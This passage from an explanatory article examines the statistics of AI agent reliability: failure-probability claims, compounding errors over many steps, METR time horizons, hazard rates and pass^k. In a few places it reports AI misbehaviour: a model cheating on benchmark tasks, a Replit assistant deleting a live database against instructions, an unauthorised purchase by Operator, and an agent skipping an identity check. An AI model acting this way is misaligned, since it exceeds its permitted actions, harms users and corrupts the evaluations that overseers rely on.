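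For the billing assistant, which reads account summaries and policy documents but cannot change an account, he gives a sample claim. The company accepts a given version of the service for a given population of customers only if the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure, per conversation, is below 2.5 per cent. Severe failures might include materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is settled. The upper bound allows for luck in the test. Over many repeated assessments, the procedure used to calculate it would give a figure at or above the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time. If the assessors estimate 1.8 per cent with an upper bound of 2.9 per cent, the assistant does not pass, even though the estimate is below the limit.

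The numbers are invented, but they show that a well-formed claim can still be far from demanding. A limit of 2.5 per cent allows one severe failure in forty conversations. As a probability of failure on demand, it would fall in the band for SIL 1, the least strict of the four safety integrity levels.

### HIP-LLM and the assumption of a fresh start

Xingyu Zhao also co-authored HIP-LLM, a worked-out method for calculating such probabilities. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a specified number of future tasks without failure, when those tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile. If the model succeeds on a random task with probability p, it completes n tasks in a row with probability pⁿ.

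Several models were tested on four public sets of questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 90.9 per cent of a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but only 55.2 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 per cent on the same two sets. A model's overall reliability depends on how often its users ask each kind of question. With nine yes/no questions for every exam question, GPT-4o's success rate is 0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 0.552, or 87.3 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for the reverse mix and for ten questions in a row.

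| Mix of questions | GPT-4o, one question | GPT-4o, ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5, one question | Sonnet 4.5, ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% yes/no, 10% exam | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
| 10% yes/no, 90% exam | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

Changing the mix of questions more than triples GPT-4o's failure probability, from 12.7 to 41.2 per cent, even though the model and its test results stay the same. Sonnet 4.5 is much less sensitive to the mix because its two scores are close together. GPT-4o would be more reliable only for users whose questions are at least 97 per cent yes/no. These mixes are illustrative, since the researchers had no records of real use and based their default profile on the sizes of the question sets.

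HIP-LLM also shows how much an estimate depends on the assessor's prior beliefs. Bayesian methods combine test results with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed beforehand. In simple cases, a prior works like a few imaginary test results added to the real ones. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 10 test tasks, and the assessor considers priors that add one to three failures and one to three successes. The estimated failure probability then ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or 29 to 43 per cent. With 300 failures in 1,000 tasks, the same priors give 30.0 to 30.2 per cent. HIP-LLM reports the whole range. It also groups related tasks, such as two kinds of programming, so that results for one inform the estimate for the other.

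The method explicitly excludes agentic workflows. It assumes that every task begins in a fresh session and that the outcome of one task doesn't influence the next. A tester can meet these assumptions with a chat model by opening a new conversation for each task. With an agent, the tester would also have to restore every file and database the agent had changed. In live operation, changes such as refunds recorded in the shop's ledger remain in place, so one task can affect the next.

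Without independence, the long-run share of failed tasks can still be meaningful, but the formula pⁿ no longer follows from it. Suppose the refund agent handles ten requests a day, and on one day in a hundred a mistaken note in its memory makes all ten fail. It then fails on 1 per cent of tasks. If the failures were independent, the probability of a day without any would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, but here it is 99 per cent. Testing ten requests on a single day would give almost no information about the bad days.

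Some of the same researchers have tried to model this kind of dependence. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of test questions in long conversations without clearing the history. They fitted a statistical model in which a conversation moves between hidden states with different success rates. For Claude's answers to reading questions, they chose three states, which had success rates of 95, 66 and 16 per cent. Whichever state a conversation was in, it usually stayed there for the next question. They conclude that ignoring such dependence may make reliability estimates overconfident.

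Their simulations support the general point, but the evidence from the real conversations is thin. The three-state version of their model predicted later answers only marginally better than the one-state version. When the researchers shuffled the recorded results, which should destroy any effect of sequence, the uncertainty in the estimate stayed about the same. Their model also treats the order of tasks as random, although they acknowledge that users tend to ask a coding assistant to write code first and debug it afterwards, and change what they ask in response to earlier failures.

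### Which agents can have a definition

Researchers have estimated a failure probability for a narrow enough task. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026, *More Agents, More Reliable?*) assessed the last stage of a system that looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical substance. Each substance counted as one demand, and a run failed unless the list of statements matched the European Chemicals Agency's record exactly. They assumed that 80 per cent of the substances users look up have more than one hazard statement, and ran each of three models ten times on each of nine substances. GPT-5-mini never failed in its 90 runs, and they estimated its probability of failure on demand at between 0.05 and 3.6 per cent, depending on the prior.

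That range was calculated as if the ten runs on each substance were independent evidence. Counting each substance once instead raised the upper end to 34 per cent. All seven failures of a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, involved the same substance. On these results, a laboratory's failure rate would depend on how often it looked up that substance, from zero if it never did to more than half if it looked up nothing else. The definition was complete, but nine substances were far too few for a precise estimate. It also applied only to a very limited agent, because this stage read saved copies of web pages and had no actions to choose between.

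A failure probability can also be defined for the refund agent, which is more typical. Its task has a beginning and an end, the shop can limit its tools, the ledger shows where the money went, and past requests provide an operational profile. Xingyu Zhao, who calls a full framework for agents a further research task, adds that the profile has to include the state of the environment, the availability of tools and any human intervention, and that the assessment has to cover intermediate actions and side effects as well as the final result. This is laborious for a shop but possible in principle. Rabanser and colleagues' objections are therefore much weaker for an agent with a bounded task, a limited set of tools and a checkable end state than for agents in general.

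The owner of an agent that takes any instruction and may use any website or program could still define one dangerous failure, such as a payment to an account outside an approved list, and count how often it happens per 1,000 hours of operation. This rate would accurately describe the work done so far. To use it as a probability for the next 1,000 hours, the owner would have to assume that people will keep giving the agent similar work, but people value an open-ended agent because they can give it new kinds of work.

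## How do errors build up over a task of many steps?

The refund agent's failure probability applies to a whole task, but developers often know more about single steps, such as how often the agent opens the right customer's record. An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still fail often at a long task. Its failure rate depends largely on whether it can correct its mistakes and whether they become more frequent as the task goes on.

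### The series rule

If an agent must get all n steps of a task right, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. The same formula applies to n independent tasks in a row. Engineers use this series rule for chains of components in which one failure disables the chain, such as the sensor, logic solver and valve at the gas plant.

An agent that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps completes a 50-step task 60.5 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds at 99.9 per cent completes it 95.1 per cent of the time. To complete the task 99.9 per cent of the time, an agent would need a success rate per step of 0.999^(1/50), which allows about 2 failures per 100,000 steps.

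Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the rule to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a flawless run drops to s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the agent's accuracy on each step. For a 50 per cent chance of a flawless run, that is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 per cent. A gain of 0.9 percentage points in single-step accuracy therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

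The series rule assumes that the steps are equally reliable, that they fail independently and that no error can be repaired. Unequal steps barely affect the calculation for a task of known length. If the error rate is 0.5 per cent in the first 25 steps and 1.5 per cent in the last 25, the agent completes 60.5 per cent of its tasks, the same as with a constant 1 per cent. But extrapolating to longer tasks can be misleading. If the error rate keeps rising by one percentage point every 25 steps, the agent completes a 100-step task 13 per cent of the time, while the rule with a constant 1 per cent predicts 37 per cent.

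The assumption of independence matters more. If errors cluster in a few tasks, as the refund agent's failures did on its bad days, more tasks are free of errors than the series rule predicts.

### Errors that the agent can repair

Programmers make many mistakes and still finish their programs, because they find the mistakes through failed tests and compiler errors and fix them. An agent can do the same when it gets feedback that something went wrong. If it errs at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs a fraction c of its errors, its chance of completing an n-step task becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. The table applies this formula to 50 steps with a 1 per cent error rate per step.

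| Share of errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 60.5% |
| 50% | 77.8% |
| 90% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 99.5% |
| 99.8% | 99.9% |

Repairing nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. It is often easier, since a failed test helps the agent find the error. The last row is much harder to reach, because the agent would have to miss no more than one error in 500. The remaining errors are likely to be the ones that look right to the agent. For example, if two customers share a name and the agent opens the wrong record, nothing on the screen will reveal the mistake. The formula also ignores the extra steps that each repair takes, which can themselves go wrong.

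Whether an error becomes a dangerous failure also depends on when it is corrected. The refund agent can correct a wrong lookup any time before it pays, but after that it may be unable to get the money back. A safety engineer would therefore care more about how many errors remain when the agent issues the payment than about how many it makes along the way.

### Time horizons and the constant hazard rate

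Few real tasks have a fixed number of steps, and an agent may take a different route from the one a person would take. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long people with relevant skills need to complete it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced a measure based on task length, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

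To estimate it, METR runs an agent several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than twenty hours. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

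Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with one adjustable number, taken from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that this rate stays constant throughout the task, as it does for a radioactive atom, so an agent's 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. On this model, an agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a one in four chance of completing two days' work. This is the series rule with minutes of human work in place of steps.

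Under a constant hazard, the horizon for any success rate q is the 50 per cent horizon multiplied by ln(q) / ln(0.5). The 80 per cent horizon is therefore about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, the 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon about tenfold. Ord compared this prediction with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. Its 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 15 minutes. The ratio was about a quarter rather than the predicted third, but the difference was within the margin of error.

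He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the attempt fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Human results did not follow the same pattern. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6 per cent at twelve hours, but it was more than 20 per cent.

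### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger, as for a part that wears out, and falls if k is smaller. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He considered this encouraging for long tasks, because an agent that had got through the early part seemed increasingly likely to finish.

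Ord changed his mind within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was convinced because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values near 0.6. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a more flexible curve always fits at least as well.

The change matters a great deal for reliability targets, as a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours shows.

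| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The Weibull and constant-hazard curves both give a 50 per cent chance of success at 16 hours. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, as in the Weibull curve, more of the failures in those 16 hours come early. Success is then less likely than under a constant hazard for tasks shorter than 16 hours, and more likely for longer ones. At 32 hours, the Weibull curve gives a 35 per cent chance of success and the constant-hazard curve gives 25 per cent.

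METR's own curve fits about as well as the Weibull. Hamilton compared them for 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven. But Ord pointed out that the Weibull gives a 99 per cent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but he concluded that the 99 per cent horizons are deeply uncertain. That seems right, because nearly all the information in the data comes from tasks that models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Hamilton reckoned that it could take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very low failure rates.

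### Why METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon

METR reports horizons only at 50 and 80 per cent success. A METR researcher said in January 2026 that a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of flaws. If 2 per cent of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its estimated 99 per cent horizon would be zero. The tasks would need to be very short too, and METR finds short tasks harder to design and harder to time people on.

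Models also sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial. In a research note, METR (2026) rescored Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only turned failures into passes, the model's estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The curve fitted to the results has only two parameters, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten all of it. METR also tried a version of the curve in which a model fails at least one task in 200, however easy the tasks are, and this predicted new results about as well as the standard curve. Under that version, a model's success rate never reaches 99.9 per cent, so it has no 99.9 per cent horizon.

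METR's formula can give unreliable estimates at high success rates. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the curve to METR's public data and found 50 per cent horizons of about 3 hours for OpenAI's o3 (2025) and 11 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). With his slopes, the formula gives 99 per cent horizons of 70 seconds for o3 and 20 seconds for Opus 4.6. It is far more likely that the fit is unreliable at this extreme than that the newer model is worse at easy tasks.

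How long a short task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks taking half an hour. If so, an agent that succeeds on fewer than 99 per cent of half-hour tasks may gain little from having its work split into pieces of a few minutes.

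Even the 50 per cent horizon has become hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR was warning by May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and only five of its 228 tasks were that long. In June METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating, which statistical methods could not correct for. It was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if METR left those runs out and more than 270 if cheating counted as success.

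METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and includes longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If the 50 per cent horizon is 40 hours, the 99 per cent horizon is 35 minutes under a constant hazard and two minutes under a Weibull distribution with shape 0.6. Under a constant hazard, the 99 per cent horizon is about six doublings behind the 50 per cent horizon, so at the current pace it would reach 40 hours in a little under two years.

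The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons' actual lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. A shop can therefore infer little about how well an agent would handle refunds from its horizon on software tasks.

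### Why the curve cannot show the direction of the hazard

METR's tasks are all different, and a two-hour task is not the first half of a four-hour one. A hazard that falls as tasks get longer may therefore not be falling during any single task, although Hamilton and Ord both read the curve that way. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within each task.

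Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. In the first hour, 27 per cent of all attempts fail. Of the attempts that survive eight hours, only 4.5 per cent fail in the ninth. The failure rate falls because almost all the attempts that survive that long are at the easier tasks, not because the agent has become more careful.

Tasks of the same length do vary this much. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5's chance of passing each task had been 50 per cent, only about 3 per cent of the tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

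Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, studied what the curve can show about the hazard within a task. In his model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a hazard of Weibull shape k. He proved that if a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has shape 0.6, the shape within tasks can be any value of 0.6 or more. The hazard within tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not settle which. Similarly, for METR's S-shaped curve, the shape within tasks can be any value from β upwards, so a β of 1 or less leaves a constant or rising hazard possible.

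Repeated runs of the same task can help, because the difficulty is the same each time. Under a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as completing an equally difficult two-hour task once, since both require surviving two hours at the same risk. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of the two-hour task is riskier than the first, so completing the one-hour task twice is easier, and is as likely as completing a single task somewhat shorter than two hours. In general, the equivalent single task is longer than the repeated task by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 2 for a constant hazard, 1.4 for a rising hazard with k = 2, and 4 for a falling hazard with k = 0.5. Ruiqi Zhao therefore measured how far apart the curves were for one success and for two successes in two runs (pass^2).

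He applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. GPT-5.2 was as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a task of about 82 minutes (95 per cent interval 69 to 119 minutes). With a constant hazard, the second task would be 120 minutes long. No model's interval indicated a falling hazard in either release. In the older release, the intervals for the five strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, all indicated a rising hazard.

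The results from the newer release are less consistent. Nine of the ten strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard when he used all the tasks, but none did when he kept only those that METR had timed people on. He does not know why. Possible causes include errors in the human times and a mix of tasks that changes with task length.

These results rest on several assumptions that he says cannot be verified from the data. He assumes that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty, that METR's S-shaped curve is right, and that the choice of which tasks to rerun did not depend on how hard they were. He also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. A server fault that hits several runs at once would make their results agree, which would look like a rising hazard. To guard against this, he repeated the analysis with pairs of runs that METR had started in different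 batches. The hazard still appeared to rise for all five models in the older release, and for three of the five models in the newer release that had enough such pairs.

Finally, he has to assume that an agent doing a one-hour task faces the same risks as it would in the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, the same numbers could mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. His criticism of the falling-hazard reading is convincing because it follows from the mathematics, but his evidence for a rising hazard is suggestive at best. He says researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

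### Sinha's running sums

Sinha and colleagues built a task that can be any length. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a failure to carry out known instructions.

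All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested in this way got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no errors by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent, a model's chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model added correctly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy measured this way declined as the run went on.

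To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so the length of the text accounted for some of the decline. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that this comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another. Larger models coped better with length but not with their own errors. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse after a faulty one.

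Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than for older models. The Qwen3 models may have avoided it partly because their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. An agent often cannot ignore its earlier steps, because it has to build on a file it wrote an hour ago or a record it opened earlier.

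The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that 20, 33 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled it, as when an agent kept rewording the same useless search. They acknowledge these judgments are subjective.

Attempts to get the models to correct their errors had mixed results. When the researchers told models to recheck the total before each new step, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, though this method suits a running sum because the model needs only the latest total from its earlier turns.

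In a separate test, models received all the words at once and had to give the final sum. The researchers measured the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. This was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the series rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, it could do only about ten additions if the required success rate were 99.9 per cent.

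### The September 2026 degradation study

Shubhra Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, compared models more broadly, testing nine mostly older ones in 10,664 runs. Three of the four tasks gave the model a series of instructions, such as changes to account balances. In the fourth, the model worked as an agent and had to follow a hidden chain of nodes, calling a tool to inspect each node and learn where to go next. The table shows four models' results on this fourth task, along with the 16-step result that the series rule would predict from the 8-step result.

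| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Mittal concludes that success follows the series rule, which fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But for the three larger models in the table, success fell faster than the rule predicts. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell, so small differences mean little. The drop from 87 to 13 per cent is too large to be chance. Testing Qwen2.5-72B only at up to four steps would have revealed no failures.

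Accuracy per step also fell during long runs, from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. Mittal describes this as a rising hazard, but a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed, and this average seems to include steps that agents took after a first mistake. Agents rarely recovered from such mistakes, so the decline may reflect the lasting effect of early errors as much as a growing risk of new ones. Mittal also found that models failed sooner when given a shortened history, whereas Sinha and colleagues saw the opposite with running sums. A plausible reason is that the trimming removed some of the models' own earlier working, which they still needed.

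Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are higher than the average success rate per step would imply. That average is 61 per cent, and the forecasts are 42 per cent for a task of 8 steps and 24 per cent for one of 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. Mittal does not explain the averaging, but the figures are probably averages of separate forecasts for each model and task. If half the combinations had a success rate of 99 per cent per step and the other half 23 per cent, the average rate would be 61 per cent, and the average forecast would be 46 per cent at 8 steps and 18 per cent at 100. At 100 steps, the better half would succeed 37 per cent of the time and the other half practically never, so the average would not describe any single agent.

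## Why does a benchmark pass rate not give the reliability of a deployed system?

Developers usually summarise an agent's results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, as a pass rate. This average over tasks can hide which ones the agent fails and how badly. It also comes from runs that testers carried out one at a time, whereas a deployed agent may do a million runs a day in systems that other agents are also changing.

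### How success is spread over tasks

GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on roughly another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed third half the time, its overall pass rate is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 50 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing each task would have the same pass rate.

Repeated runs distinguish the two agents. The 2024 paper "τ-bench" introduced a benchmark of simulated customer service and a measure called pass^k, which is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. On the assumption above, GPT-5's pass^8 is 1/3 + 1/3 × (1/2)⁸, or about 33 per cent. For the agent that tosses a coin on every task, it is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4 per cent.

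*WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that deal with users, gives the usual way to estimate pass^k. Testers run each task n times and calculate the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so that task's estimated pass^2 is 54 per cent.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports pass^8 for recent models on auditing tasks. The last column below shows what pass^8 would be if each model's chance of passing were the same on every task.

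| Model | Pass rate | pass^8 | pass^8 with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | below 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | below 0.01% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same pass rate, but nearly two thirds of Gemini's successes were on tasks that it passed all eight times. Kimi had practically no such tasks. Kimi was also inconsistent on the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), where each model had 20 runs per task. It passed 94 per cent of the tasks at least once but only 18 per cent in all 20 runs (its pass^20), so its results must have been mixed on at least three quarters of them. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by pass rate, at 58 per cent, but second by pass^20, at 47 per cent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores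 were only a third to a half as high when all three runs of a task had to succeed as when one was enough.

A high pass^8 means that an agent can repeat the same task reliably, not that it will get through eight different tasks. GPT-5's chance of passing eight tasks drawn at random is 0.4 per cent, the same as the coin-tossing agent's. The spread in success rates across tasks is useful only to an owner who can tell which tasks the agent does reliably. Suppose the refund agent succeeds every time in the shop's own currency and fails every time in a foreign one. The shop can send foreign refunds to a person until a developer fixes the fault. If the agent instead fails at random on half of all refunds, the shop can't predict which ones will fail, so a person has to check every one.

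A task may not be safe to hand over to an agent even if the agent always passes it in testing. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) states that success in every trial does not establish that the probability of success is one. For example, an agent that passes a task 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of passing it eight times in a row.

When success rates vary widely between tasks, the average can also differ greatly from the rate on a typical task. An agent with success rates of 99, 95 and 20 per cent on three tasks has a pass rate of 71 per cent, although its median rate is 95 per cent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, estimated how much this variation affects time horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty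 for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a task drawn at random. The size of this gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, and its 80 per cent horizons for random tasks were about twice as long as METR's published ones. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

### Severity

In 2025 an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In a pass rate, that run would count as one failure, the same as a run in which the assistant formatted a date wrongly.

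A run that passes can still contain a dangerous act, as with Operator's unauthorised purchase. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already given a booking number. The caller happens to be the right person, but someone who guessed the number could get into the account the same way.

The Princeton researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, check the full record of each run for violations of listed rules. To calculate a safety score, they multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracted the result from 1. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model scored 0.97 even though it broke a rule on about one task in twenty, with an average severity between medium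 and high.

The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent could still have a good average. The safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation on 1 per cent. A high-severity violation counts four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas aviation's limits become a hundred times stricter with each class of severity.

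### Runs and agents that affect one another

Testers normally give each run its own fresh copy of the environment, so they miss failures that occur only when runs share one. For example, a customer might ask a shop for a refund by email and then again by chat. Two copies of the agent check the ledger at the same moment, find no refund, and both pay. Each run would have passed a test on its own because it made one correct payment. Repeating the same tests would not reveal the failure.

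Handovers between agents create a similar gap. Suppose one agent summarises customers' messages and a second uses the summaries to pay refunds. The first gets 99 per cent of its summaries right, and the second pays correctly 99 per cent of the time when the summary is right. By the series rule, the pair should succeed on at least 98 per cent of requests. They do better if the second agent notices some of the wrong summaries, but neither pass rate measures how often it does. Rabanser and colleagues worry that later agents can accept something an earlier agent made up, so that several fail together and the error is hard to detect. They list this as a question for future research and did not test it.

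Automatic grading also misses effects that nobody thought to check. METR reports that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks graded it. METR also describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, which often involves other people and results that no program can score.

### Exposure and simultaneous failure

A service that handles a million tasks a day and fails dangerously once per million tasks averages one dangerous failure a day. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the first section took thirty years to accumulate 90 million flight hours, but this service would complete 90 million tasks in three months. Limiting it to one dangerous failure every three years would require a failure rate of about one per billion tasks.

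The timing of these failures also matters. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same refund agent, and each shop has a one in 10,000 chance on any day that the agent pays everyone wrongly. The expected number of wrong payments is the same whether the shops fail independently or all together. If they fail independently, about one shop fails each day, and a bank can probably reverse the payments. If they fail together, all 10,000 shops pay the wrong people on the same day, once every 27 years on average.

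Copies of a language-model agent are closer to the second case, because they have the same weights and often the same instructions. If a bank changed the date format in its records, or the model's provider released an update, every copy would be affected within hours. The Boeing 787's four generator control units had the same problem with their counter. A thousand human clerks would also make mistakes, but they would be less likely to all start making the same one at the same time.

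### The Princeton experiments

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure several properties that a pass rate leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

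Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. They also made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The team used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

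| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instruction is reworded |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
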